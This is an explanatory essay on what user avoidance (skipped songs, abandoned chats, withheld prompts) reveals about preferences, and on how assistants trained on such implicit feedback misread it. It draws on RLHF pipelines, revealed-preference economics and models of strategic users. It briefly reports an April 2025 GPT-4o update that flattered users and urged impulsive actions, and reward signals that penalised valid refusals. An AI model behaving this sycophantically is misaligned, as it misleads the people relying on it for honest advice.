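# What User Avoidance Reveals About Preferences, and How Assistants Trained on It Can Misread It

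## Three kinds of avoidance and how they become training data

Recommender systems choose which songs, videos or products to show each person, relying heavily on what that person did before. AI assistants such as ChatGPT increasingly learn from their users too, and part of the evidence is avoidance. An avoidance signal is any case where a user did not do something they could have done, or stopped doing it, and a system records or could infer this. Examples include not clicking an item, leaving a conversation, and not sending a prompt to an assistant. Developers who train on such signals infer people's preferences from what they chose among the options they had. Economists call these revealed preferences and have long argued about how far to trust them. Avoidance makes the inference harder because people avoid things for many reasons besides dislike.

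A listener on a music service may skip a song she enjoys because she expects a full play to bring her a week of songs like it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) give nearly the same example in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, where a Spotify user ignores a "guilty pleasure". Some of the people they surveyed reported doing this in real life, and nearly half reported adapting their behaviour to a recommendation algorithm in some way. The researchers call a user strategic if she considers how her reaction will change later recommendations, and naive if she reacts to each item only for its value at that moment.

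Suppose two people each ask an assistant one question and close the window after the answer. One got what he needed and the other gave up. Both abandoned the conversation, meaning they ended it without a click, reply or further request, but only the satisfied one is a case of good abandonment. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 users, including a man who wanted financial advice but never felt comfortable describing his income and children. He gave generic information, found the answer less helpful and left. From a log of that chat, the assistant would appear to have answered poorly, although the problem began when he withheld those details.

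People often withhold details when they ask medical questions, too. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026) had 15 people think aloud while asking an assistant health questions. Four thought it safer to disclose nothing personal and asked only broad questions, such as what commonly causes stomach pain. Five first tested the assistant on things they already knew, and withheld their details if the answers disappointed them. Eight did not know what to disclose, because the empty text box gave them no hint. A self-censored prompt is a request that the user wanted to make but withheld, softened or disguised. That definition fits the participants who were cautious but not those who were unsure what to disclose, though their messages could look alike. Because the scenarios were fictional, participants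 had no secrets of their own to protect, so the study is better evidence of how people hold back than of how often they do.

### From a reaction to a trained model

Developers usually fit an assistant to people's judgements with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) outlines a process in which annotators choose the better of two answers to the same query. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how good a response is, and then adjust the assistant to make responses with high predicted scores more probable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. People's preferences are therefore one of several influences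 on a modern assistant.

Users react to responses for free, whereas annotators have to be paid and judge conversations in which they had no need of their own. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or "not interested". Implicit feedback is behaviour that developers read as a judgement although the user did not intend it as one, such as viewing time, rephrasing a request or leaving. Usage of these terms varies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls a heart emoji implicit, although users attach it deliberately.

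Han and colleagues' work at Meta shows how user reactions become training data for a model. A user of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a response and select a heart, which the system logs. About 0.1 percent of responses receive one. The developers then label each response 1 if it received a heart and 0 if not. The 1 records a user's judgement, but the 0 is a pseudo-label, a "good" or "bad" mark that a program assigns from behaviour without anyone having judged the response. The team built a training set of a million examples and raised the share of hearts to 10 percent, which leaves about 900,000 zeros.

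The reward model learns from these examples to predict *p*, the probability of a heart. Its penalty is −log *p* when the user gave a heart and −log(1 − *p*) when the user didn't. Without a heart, the penalty is 0.69 for a prediction of 50 percent and 0.05 for a prediction of 5 percent, so each example without a heart lowers the model's prediction for similar responses. The effect is equally strong whether the response annoyed the user or delighted someone who never uses emojis. Finally, the assistant generates four candidate responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training moves the assistant towards the best-scoring one. Separate rewards for helpfulness and safety limit how much the hearts can influence the assistant. These limits are needed because, as Han and colleagues found, the heart model sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals, which seldom get hearts from users.

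Other developers turn silence into training data more directly. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes training a code-completion model on programmers' reactions. If the programmer does not press the Tab key within ten seconds, or starts editing something else, the software reports the suggestion as not accepted, and that report is used as the reward, without a reward model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes training models for chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One signal is 1 if the user continues the conversation within ten minutes and 0 otherwise, so a user who leaves satisfied after one answer is recorded as 0.

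That label suits Nie and colleagues better than it would suit the maker of a general assistant, because their stated goal is engagement. They also treat user signals as noisy. Their main reward came from trained annotators' judgements, and they ended up using predictions of whether a user would continue or give a thumbs-up only to select training examples. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the code editor Cursor can collect user reactions, update its coding model, check it and release it in about five hours, so a misread reaction could affect the product the same day.

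Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, put the underlying problem in one line, with copying an answer as the example:

*Y* = *Y*\* × *T*

Here *Y*\* is 1 if the user likes the response, *T* is 1 if the user would copy a response they liked, and *Y* is 1 if the log records a copy. *Y* is 1 only when *Y*\* and *T* are both 1. The other three combinations (liked but not copied, disliked by someone who would have copied a response they liked, disliked by someone who would not) are all logged as 0.

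Suppose that 80 percent of users like the answers to factual questions and 80 percent like the replies in casual conversation. Half of those who like a factual answer copy it, but only 5 percent of those who like a casual reply do. The log will then show copies of 40 percent of the factual answers and 4 percent of the casual replies. A reward model that fits this log perfectly will score the factual answers ten times as high, even though users like both kinds of response equally often. The error matters less when training compares several answers to the same prompt, as in the work of Han and colleagues, because those answers all belong to the same kind of task. It persists if some of the answers invite more action than others. For example, users are more likely to reply to an answer that ends with a question than to one that settles the matter.

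### Choosing, wanting and benefiting

"Preference" can mean what someone chooses, what they want, or what is good for them. The listener skips a song she wants to hear because she also wants varied recommendations next week. Her skip is decent evidence of what she wants recommended, but bad evidence of whether she wants to hear the song. Neither a skip nor a full play shows whether she would be better off with more such songs. Cen and colleagues distinguish her situation from that of a person torn between "junk" and "healthy" content, whose wants would conflict even without an algorithm to manage.

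Explicit feedback brings a system closer to what people want, but it can still miss what is good for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. A small group of users tried the update before release and seemed to like it, which helped persuade the company to launch it. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company blamed a combination of changes, so the new reward was probably not the sole cause.

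The patient with stomach pain, by contrast, chooses to ask a vague question but wants a specific answer. It is unclear whether she should give the missing detail, because the rules that protect health information in medical settings don't cover mainstream chatbots (*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, 2026). An assistant that coaxed the detail out of her would give a better answer but might still do her a disservice.

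### Rival explanations

The table sets out what a simple pipeline, one that treats every missing reaction as a negative, would make of each kind of avoidance.

| Kind of avoidance | What the system records | Label from a simple pipeline | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing over an item | The item appeared; the user skipped it, played it briefly or did not click | 0, "not interested" | Dislike; strategy (she likes it but does not want more of it); interruption; not noticing it |
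| Leaving a conversation | The time of the last message, and no reply within a set period | 0, "unsatisfactory response" | Satisfaction; dislike of the answer; interruption; privacy (the next question would have revealed too much) |
| Withholding a prompt or a detail | Nothing, if the user sends no prompt; otherwise a vaguer or altered prompt | None for the missing prompt; for a vaguer one, whatever label the answer earns, as if the user had asked for no more | Privacy; not knowing that the detail matters; strategy (testing the assistant first, or keeping a topic out of its training data); lack of interest |

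Not noticing is an easy explanation to underrate in a chat, where the answer is the only thing on the screen. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tracked the gaze and mouse movements of 59 paid workers as they questioned language models, and found a group of reading patterns in which people barely read the response. The workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation. People at home have no such minimum, so they may read even less.

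A patient who omits a medical detail may not be trying to hide it. According to *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), patients leave things out of a first message partly because they don't know what is important, and they do so with doctors as well as chatbots.

Some evidence also supports privacy concerns as a reason for avoidance, though they explain less than one might expect. Respondents in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) disagreed on average with the statement that their chats would stay private. *LLMs for health* (Beets, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,388 people in the Netherlands and found that those who perceived greater risks were less willing to share health information with a chatbot. But almost all participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reported sharing more when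 a chatbot seemed empathetic, and most took no steps to protect themselves. People can distrust a system and confide in it anyway, so a general worry about privacy does not establish why a particular detail is missing.

### How an assistant differs from a feed

A feed usually offers a list, so when someone picks the fourth video, even a crude system can compare it with the three they passed over. An assistant usually shows one answer, so a user who leaves after reading it hasn't chosen another answer over it. Chang and colleagues note that chat also has almost no clicks, the main training signal for search engines and recommenders, and that only 1 to 3 percent of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

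Users give an assistant feedback in words when they rephrase a request, point out a mistake or ask for what was missing. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations turn by turn and found such feedback in more than half of the users' later messages. Praise was rare, and some of it went to models for complying with requests they should have refused. A written complaint is far more informative than a skip because the user can say what was wrong. But this evidence excludes people who left after the first answer.

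Users can also type things that are false. Zhang and colleagues interviewed a woman who was uncomfortable sharing her weight and made up a figure when she asked for diet advice. If she gave the answer a thumbs-up, she would be approving a diet based on the wrong weight. The interviews took place in mid-2023, and most interviewees believed that their input improved the system, either as a sign of how good its answers were or as material for later ones. People who believe that have a reason to manage what they type, much as the listener manages what she plays.

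When the listener skips a song, the service records that it offered the song and she moved on. The log has no such record for the question the patient never asked, because nobody offered it to her. Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. Unsent prompts fit this description if embarrassing questions are the most likely to go unasked. In that case, an assistant that learns what people need from the prompts they do send will underestimate the need for answers to those questions.

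## Arguments about inferring preferences from choices

A developer who labels a skipped song "not interested" is applying an idea from the economics of the 1930s. At the time, economists explained what people buy by its utility, roughly the satisfaction it gives them, but most thought utility couldn't be measured. In a 1938 paper, Paul Samuelson set out to eliminate "the last vestiges of utility analysis" and to base the theory of demand on purchases, which anyone can observe, as Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*.

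### What a purchase reveals

Samuelson's theory assumes that a person who buys bundle A when she could have afforded bundle B never buys B when she could afford A. Economists now call this consistency condition the weak axiom of revealed preference.

Suppose apples cost $1, pears cost $2, and a shopper with $10 buys six apples and two pears. She could have bought two apples and three pears for $8, so she has revealed that she prefers the basket she bought. The next week apples cost $2 and pears $1, and she buys two apples and three pears. Her choices are consistent if she had only $7 to spend, because the old basket now costs $14, but they violate the axiom if she had $14 and could have bought the old basket again.

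An observer who trusts the axiom can infer that the shopper ranks her basket above every other basket she could have afforded, and can predict that she will not choose any of those when she can afford hers. In 1950 Houthakker extended the axiom to chains of choices and showed that a shopper who obeys the extended version buys as if she were maximising a utility function. Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases. Economists now use these functions to predict choices they have not observed, much as a recommender scores a song the listener has never heard.

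Inferring a preference from a choice means ranking what a person took above what she left, so the observer has to know what else she could have taken. In a shop, the observer can work that out from the prices and her budget. When someone scrolls past a video, the alternatives include the next video, a phone call and going to bed. Even under Samuelson's theory, the skip shows only that she preferred something else, and she may still like the video a good deal.

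### The last apple

In the older theory, people choose things because they prefer them. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory starts from the choices instead and treats a preference ordering as a formal description of them. Consistency then becomes a property of the choices alone, regardless of motive. The economist Amartya Sen had questioned this approach since *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), and in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) he called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused".

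In his best-known example, a dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or take nothing. She takes nothing because taking the last one would be rude, but she would have taken an apple if there had been two. The first choice reveals a preference for nothing over an apple, and the second reveals the reverse, since she could still have taken nothing. Together the choices violate the weak axiom, yet nobody who knows about table manners would find her behaviour odd. An observer who saw only the first choice would wrongly conclude that she does not care for apples.

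In Sen's other example, which Bossert and Suzumura (2008) retell in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, a man's choice depends on information rather than manners. He accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but he would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because he would infer something about the house from the offer. Similarly, a reader might open an article about rashes on one site but ignore the same article on another, where it sits between two advertisements for miracle cures. She ignores it because of her opinion of the site, so her choice not to click reveals little about her interest in rashes.

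Moral conviction can also lead people to avoid things they enjoy. Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) distinguishes sympathy, where another person's suffering makes one feel worse, from commitment, where one acts against a wrong even if doing so makes one worse off. A listener acts from commitment if she stops playing a singer's music because of how he treated his family, even though she misses the songs. Sen concluded that a single preference ranking cannot represent such a person and that economists need rankings of rankings, which can express, for instance, which preferences she would rather have.

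Bossert and Suzumura propose that the observer list the options a social norm rules out on each menu, then compare a person's choice only with the options the norm permits. This makes the guest's behaviour consistent again. The norm rules out taking the last apple, so leaving it reveals nothing about whether she likes apples, and her choice from the fuller basket reveals that she does.

The repair works only for an observer who already knows the norm. Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restriction on what the list may contain, so an observer who could write it freely could make any behaviour look consistent by declaring that everything the person left was forbidden. The list has to come from knowledge of the person and her surroundings, which Sen said choices alone could not supply. A streaming service faces the same difficulty when a father skips a violent film while his children are in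 the room, because its log records the film and the skip but not that the children were there.

### Choice and belief

Another objection is that people choose among the options they believe they have. In an example Beck borrows from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. Someone who inferred from this that she likes wasabi would make bad predictions about what she will eat next.

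False beliefs can explain omissions too. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) discusses two men who both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. For Hausman, a preference is a person's ranking of alternatives by everything she considers relevant, and it leads to a choice only in combination with her beliefs and the constraints on her. An observer therefore can't infer her preference from her choice without knowing her beliefs. Similarly, a user who never asks an assistant to read a scanned letter may want that help but not know that the assistant can provide it.

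Hausman also objects to defining preferences by choices that people have never faced. If he has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade, his past choices don't show which he prefers. Saying which he *would* choose means predicting how he would act if he believed he had the choice, so the definition again depends on beliefs. Any claim about what a patient would have asked an assistant if she had felt safe is the same kind of prediction.

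### A skip as a choice between bundles

Beliefs also define a listener's options when she skips a song she enjoys. She expects playing it to lead to a week of similar songs, so she is choosing between getting both and getting neither.

Suppose that hearing the song is worth 3 to her, on any scale, but playing it would lead to a week of similar songs, and the boredom would take away 5. She skips it because 3 − 5 is less than zero. An observer who knows all this except the 3 can conclude only that the song is worth less than 5 to her. It might be worth 4, or −2 because she hates it. The observer could infer from the skip that she dislikes the song only if she expected playing it to have no effect on her feed and had nothing better to do with the next three minutes.

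A defender of revealed preference can reply that the observer has described the options badly. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's requirement that the description include "everything that matters to the agent". The listener who skips the song at home but plays it on a friend's account looks inconsistent if the observer labels both options "play the song". The contradiction disappears once the observer distinguishes "play it and get more like it" from "play it and leave no trace". She prefers the song to silence, but only when playing it won't bring her more like it.

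Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, argues that this move saves the theory with only a small concession, which she calls limited mentalism. Economists have to consider a person's mind when they describe her options, but they can still treat her preferences as patterns in her behaviour. Beck sets out Thoma's two conditions for a proper description. It must agree with what the person believes about her possible actions and their consequences, and it must include any feature she perceives whose presence or absence would change her choice.

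For the listener, checking each condition requires information that a log usually lacks. The log doesn't show what she believes about the service, and her belief matters even if it is false. For example, she may skip to protect her feed from an algorithm that in fact ignores full plays. To find out whether recording her plays changes her choice, an observer would have to compare her choices with and without recording, but an ordinary log covers only the plays that the service recorded.

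Beck doubts that Thoma's proposal keeps preferences out of the description. If a feature changes what someone chooses, the obvious explanation is that she cares about it. If so, knowing which features to include already means knowing what motivates her, and the behavioural theory includes preferences without calling them that. This is a strong objection to the claim that preferences are only patterns of choice. For someone interpreting a skip, however, the two philosophers' disagreement matters less than their agreement that the observer needs to know what the person believed.

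Vredenburgh (2020) defends the theory on different grounds in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, arguing that it can explain choices by unifying them, which means bringing many of them under one pattern. Critics complain that "she chose coffee because she prefers coffee" explains nothing if preferring coffee just means choosing it. Vredenburgh replies that they assume the wrong account of explanation. The unification argument is a reasonable defence of a recommender that predicts thousands of skips from a few regularities, but it helps less when circumstances change.

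Beck shows why with another of Thoma's cases, a woman who drinks coffee on most mornings but tea before an important meeting, to stay calm. An economist who observed her only on days without an important meeting could fit her choices perfectly with a function that always ranks coffee above tea, but would be wrong on the day of a meeting. A log of skips has the same weakness if everyone in it knew that the service was learning from their skips. Cen and colleagues warn platforms that reactions gathered under one algorithm may not match how the same people would react under another.

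### Doing nothing by default

Many omissions are hardly decisions. In *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. They list five circumstances in which the two are likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose benefits and drawbacks come at different times.

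Their evidence on passive choice comes from retirement savings. At four companies where employees had to sign up for the savings plan, between 25 and 43 percent had joined six months after being hired. At three of these companies, employees who did not join gave up large employer contributions. When the companies enrolled everyone who did not object, participation at six months was between 86 and 96 percent. If doing nothing revealed a preference, most of these workers would have disliked the plan when they had to sign up and liked it when they were enrolled automatically.

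Complexity had a smaller effect in the same direction. Each additional ten funds on a plan's menu was associated with a drop of 1.5 to 2 percentage points in participation. At two firms, offering non-participants a single ready-made combination raised participation by 10 to 22 points, even though all the other combinations remained available. The employees who then joined had stayed out because signing up was too much trouble, not because they had a low opinion of saving.

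Not clicking is very passive behaviour, and software designers choose what happens when a user does nothing. A viewer who does nothing is recorded as watching the next video if it plays automatically, but as skipping it if it waits for a click. The retirement figures come from decisions involving paperwork and large sums, so they cannot show how large the effect of defaults is in a feed. They do show that anyone interpreting an omission has to consider what the default was.

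Beshears and colleagues recommend that economists combine several ways of inferring people's interests from their behaviour, including looking at what people say they prefer and what they choose when they have to make an active decision. A user would make such a decision if an assistant asked her which of two answers she prefers.

### Concealment and unwelcome knowledge

Some people deliberately leave no sign of what they want. Kuran (1995), in *Private Truths, Public Lies*, studied what he called preference falsification, in which people misrepresent their wants because they fear how others will react. He contrasted the private preference, which a person would express without social pressure, with the public preference she actually conveys. Keeping quiet is a milder form of concealment than claiming to hold a view one does not.

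Both forms occur in prompts. An employee who suspects that his manager can read his chats may never ask how to resign, so the log contains nothing to misread. Or he may ask how a manager should respond when someone resigns. The assistant then receives an ordinary request for management advice, and even a thumbs-up would be evidence of a need he does not have. Kuran wrote about political and social pressure, where the audience is other people. His account applies to a chat only to the extent that the user imagines someone reading it.

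People also avoid information that is available and free. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews research on this behaviour. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness, choose not to take the genetic test, and investors look at their portfolios less often when markets fall. Such behaviour makes sense if people care about what they believe as well as about what happens to them. It puzzles economists who value information only for the decisions it improves, because people can always ignore what they learn.

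Someone may scroll past every article on heart disease because her father died of it. Her avoidance is then good evidence that she does not want to read about heart disease tonight, but very poor evidence that the subject is unimportant to her. A recommender will still tend to treat her avoidance as a sign of boredom.

### Self-control

All these people may know what they want, but others are conflicted and click on things they wish they would not. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare them to a party guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips. A host who judges by behaviour will refill the bowl, even though the guest may be hoping that he moves it somewhere else.

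In their model a user has an impulsive side, "system 1", and a reflective side, "system 2", whose preferences they count as the person's real ones. Each item on a platform is worth *v* on average to the reflective side while its interest lasts, and costs *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item her interest survives with probability *q*, so it lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. When it has gone she would like to leave, but with probability *p* the item in front of her appeals to the impulsive side and she moves straight on to another. She therefore consumes a further *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs her *W* and gives her nothing. The expected value of a visit is

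(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Her reflective side foresees all this, and she stays away if the result is negative.

Take *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, so that she wants five items on average, and let the platform make its content steadily harder to put down:

| Pull on the impulsive side (*p*) | Average items per visit | Value of a visit to her | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 | Visits |
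| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 | Visits |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 | Visits |
| 0.75 | 8, if she came | −0.5 | Stays away |

If a platform measured only the length of visits, its changes would appear to succeed until the user quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". When she stops coming, each item is still worth 1.5 to her while her interest lasts, which is more than the alternative. Her absence looks the same as that of someone who finds the content worthless, for whom *v* is below 1. The platform in the model aims to make its users happy, but it still makes this mistake because it treats long visits as a sign of satisfaction.

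The model simplifies by assuming that all items are random draws from the same pool and that the user can accurately estimate the value of a visit. It also assumes that the reflective self is always the one to believe, which many people would dispute. Someone who enjoyed an evening of silly videos and feels guilty the next morning did not necessarily make a mistake by watching them.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user exercises self-control mainly by not opening the app. The same reasoning extends to a single click. A viewer sees the first episode of a series, knows that she would end up watching six, and scrolls on. She likes the series, as the listener likes her song, and the log would record the same skip for both. But the listener skips to manage what the algorithm learns about her, while the viewer skips to control her own impulses. If the service promised to forget the next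 hour, the listener would play the song, but the viewer would still scroll on because she would still end up watching all six episodes.

The distinction affects what a system should do. A service that inferred that the listener secretly enjoys the song could offer it to her occasionally without flooding her feed. If it drew the same conclusion about the viewer and kept offering her the series, it would bring back a temptation she was trying to avoid. Labelling the viewer's skip "not interested" misstates her tastes but leads to recommendations she would endorse. Some people have both motives at once, and skip celebrity gossip tonight so that the feed will not tempt them with it tomorrow.

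A skip can also be a *failure* of self-control. Beshears and colleagues give the example of an investment that costs 4 now and returns 6 in the next period, offered to a person who gives future costs and returns half the weight of immediate ones. Well in advance, the investment is worth −2 + 3 = 1 to her, so she plans to make it. When the time comes, it is worth −4 + 3 = −1, so she puts it off. Someone who saves a demanding documentary for later and then skips it every evening fits this pattern. Her saving and her skipping reveal conflicting preferences, and we cannot tell from her behaviour which deserves more weight.

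### Exit and voice

Staying away altogether is the most drastic kind of avoidance. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways customers respond when a firm's product gets worse. They can stop buying it, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. A manager can tell from falling sales that something is wrong, but not what. He can learn what is wrong from a complaint, but complaining takes time and effort, and few customers will bother if a good substitute is available.

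Hirschman also noticed that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the firm loses the people whose complaints would have been most useful. A programmer who depends on correct code may abandon an assistant after two subtle errors, while casual users stay because they never notice them. The remaining feedback then comes disproportionately from people who had less reason to complain.

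Hirschman's customers had been buying regularly, so their departure suggested a decline in quality. Leaving a conversation is weaker evidence, because the user may have got what she needed, which is known as good abandonment. Cancelling a subscription is a clearer sign of trouble, but Kleinberg and colleagues observe that people who announce that they are deleting an account are often its heaviest users. Such a person may be leaving because she could not stop using the product. A cancellation form that asks for her reason lets her use what Hirschman calls voice, though she can still tick "too expensive" if the true reason embarrasses her.

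## Models of users who hold back to shape what comes later

A listener who skips a song she enjoys to get better recommendations later gives up a few minutes of pleasure now. Researchers have built mathematical models of this trade-off, which can be used to work out when holding back benefits the listener and what a platform will get wrong if it treats the skip as a sign of dislike.

### Naive and strategic policies

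In the model Cen and colleagues use, a user receives a sequence of *T* recommendations. At step *t* the platform shows an item *Z*ₜ and she responds with a behaviour *B*ₜ, such as a skip, or fifty seconds of listening followed by a "like". Her payoff *U*(*Z*ₜ, *B*ₜ) is what that response to that item is worth to her at the time. She also holds a belief *A* about how the algorithm turns everything she has done so far into the next recommendation, and she acts on this belief even if it is wrong.

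A naive user considers only the item in front of her:

choose *B*ₜ to maximise *U*(*Z*ₜ, *B*ₜ)

A strategic user chooses a policy *π*, which says how she will respond to any item that comes up:

choose *π* to maximise E[Σ *U*(*Z*ₜ, *B*ₜ)], summed over *t* = 1, …, *T*

E is the expected value, given how she will behave and how she believes the platform will react. *T* is her horizon. If *T* is 1, nothing follows the current item, so the two policies are the same.

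Cen and colleagues give the example of a user who likes a cat video but fears a feed full of them. The following numbers are illustrative. This cat video is unusually good, so watching it is worth 1 to her and skipping it is worth 0. She believes each later item will be worth 0.3 if she clicks, because most cat videos are dull, and 0.5 if she skips, because her feed will stay mixed.

| Later items | Total if she clicks | Total if she skips | What she does |
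|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Clicks |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Either |
| 10 | 4.0 | 5.0 | Skips |
| 20 | 7.0 | 10.0 | Skips |

A user who wants to shape what she is shown later skips a video she likes when ten items are still to come, but clicks on it when fewer than five remain. She might therefore skip the video on her phone but watch it on a hotel television that she will never use again.

A system that assumes she is naive will conclude from her skip that the video was worth less than 0 to her. The skip shows only that it was worth less than 2, the total she would lose on ten later items at 0.2 each. The system also misreads her clicks. If she had clicked with ten items to come, the video must have been worth at least 2 to her, but the system would infer only that it was worth more than 0. It therefore underrates the videos she skips and may also underrate the ones she watches despite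 the later loss.

When a user holds back to shape what she is shown later, her beliefs about what the platform measures determine which signal she distorts. If she thinks it counts only "likes", she can watch the whole video without liking it. If she thinks it measures viewing time, she will stop early. Two people with identical tastes but different beliefs can therefore leave quite different logs.

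The model assigns each item a separate value, so it cannot represent someone who likes every song in a week of similar songs but tires of the sameness. Cen and colleagues suggest extending it to whole sequences. The model also assumes that the user settles on her policy before the first recommendation, whereas real people change their minds about how an algorithm works. Still, it predicts that a naive user will behave the same whatever she believes about the algorithm and however long she expects to use it, while a strategic user may not. The researchers' music-player experiment tested for this difference.

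### When the platform assumes its users are naive

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) divides the interaction between a platform and a user into three phases. The platform first commits to a rule for choosing what to recommend to a user based on what she consumes, and users know the rule. During the second phase, the "cold start", the platform knows little about a new user, shows her a mixture of content and counts what she consumes. It then applies the rule and recommends one kind of content. During the cold start, an item she consumes is worth 1 to her if she likes it and −1 if she doesn't, and an item she passes over is worth 0.

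In this model, the platform has the same objective as its users. Its only mistake is to assume that they are naive during the cold start. It chooses the rule that would be best if users were naive, but they respond to that rule strategically. Haupt and colleagues call the result a naive platform equilibrium.

In the main example, users belong to a majority or a minority. Each group has its own kind of content, and both enjoy a third kind, mainstream content. The platform recommends minority content to users who have consumed any of it, and to users who have consumed neither majority nor mainstream content. It recommends majority content, which minority users never like, to everyone else.

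Suppose that a minority user likes 90 percent of mainstream items and 90 percent of minority items. The cold start is so short that she sees one item on average, equally likely to be of any kind. Later recommendations matter more, and are worth 2 to her multiplied by the share of them she likes. Her options under the platform's rule work out as follows:

| Her plan during the cold start | Value of the cold start | Chance of minority content later | Value of later content | Total |
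|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consume everything she likes | 0.60 | 81% | 1.45 | 2.05 |
| Give up mainstream content | 0.30 | 100% | 1.80 | 2.10 |

If she consumes whatever she likes, there is a 19 percent chance that she will watch something mainstream and nothing from the minority, and the platform will classify her as a majority user. So she avoids mainstream videos, although she would enjoy nine out of ten of them. When the whole group does this, the platform infers that minority users dislike the mainstream. She gains little with these numbers, but the gain grows with the weight she gives to later recommendations.

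Haupt and colleagues also claim that minority users will consume every minority item they see, even those they dislike. Their example does not support this claim, which is weaker than their argument for avoidance. Under the platform's rule, a user who has avoided the other two kinds of content gets minority content no matter how little of it she has consumed. Overconsumption would help her if the platform required more evidence.

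People who hold back also make things harder for others like them. If no other minority user watches mainstream videos, anyone who watches even one looks like a majority user. With two groups, Haupt and colleagues prove that a user who distorts her behaviour would do at least as well if the rest of her group consumed what they liked. In the example, a platform that learned nothing and recommended mainstream content to everyone would please each user 90 percent of the time, and nobody would have a reason to hold back.

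The researchers propose three interventions. First, a platform could treat the minority as larger than its data suggest, so that users need less evidence to get minority content, but some majority users would then get the wrong content. Second, it could turn on an incognito mode automatically whenever someone watches mainstream content, and promise not to base recommendations on it. Minority users who believed the promise could then enjoy the mainstream freely. But the platform would have less evidence, and a minority user who had seen little from her own group might no longer get its content later. Third, the platform could favour cold-start items that people like and that also reveal their tastes. Such items may be rare. In the example, mainstream content reveals little because everyone likes it.

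Haupt and colleagues also argue that platforms can take explicit feedback at face value, because a user can press a button without giving up anything she enjoys. This is right if the platform wants to know what to recommend, but not if it wants to know what she enjoyed. In Cen and colleagues' model, a listener can play a song to the end and press "dislike" without losing any enjoyment, so the button is the easiest signal for her to distort.

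### Why the log fails under a new algorithm

Strategic behaviour can also help a platform. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) describes a hypothetical film service that recognises only three kinds of user: those who click only on horror, only on comedy, or on anything. One user likes four in five horror films and one in five comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, her first click on a comedy rules out the horror-only type, and the service classes her as someone who clicks on anything. It then recommends horror and comedy equally, and she likes half of what she sees (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2).

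If she ignores the comedies she likes, the service classifies her as a pure horror fan and makes 99 percent of her recommendations horror. She now likes about 80 percent of them. The service also gains, because it earns money from clicks. Its classification of her is false, but it produces the best feed of the three classifications available. She has compensated for the service's crude categories, which she could do only because she knew what they were.

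The service's predictions can be wrong when it changes what it shows. Suppose it considers dropping horror and showing only comedies. Its log contains no clicks on comedies, so it predicts that she will never click. She would click on one in five, because she would no longer have a reason to hide that she likes them. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry prove that such errors can even reverse a decision. In one of their cases, a service that plans to show less toxic content predicts from its data that it will lose clicks, when it would actually gain them.

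Their stronger, general result is that the service's prediction can be wrong by nearly the largest possible amount, even if the new algorithm is almost the same as the old one and the service can describe users in very fine detail. This is because a small change in the algorithm can make a different strategy worthwhile, and the user's behaviour then changes abruptly. If users are naive, finer descriptions make the prediction as accurate as the service wants. The theorem proves that such large errors are possible but doesn't establish how common they are. They might be rare on a platform where most users are naive or find strategy too much effort.

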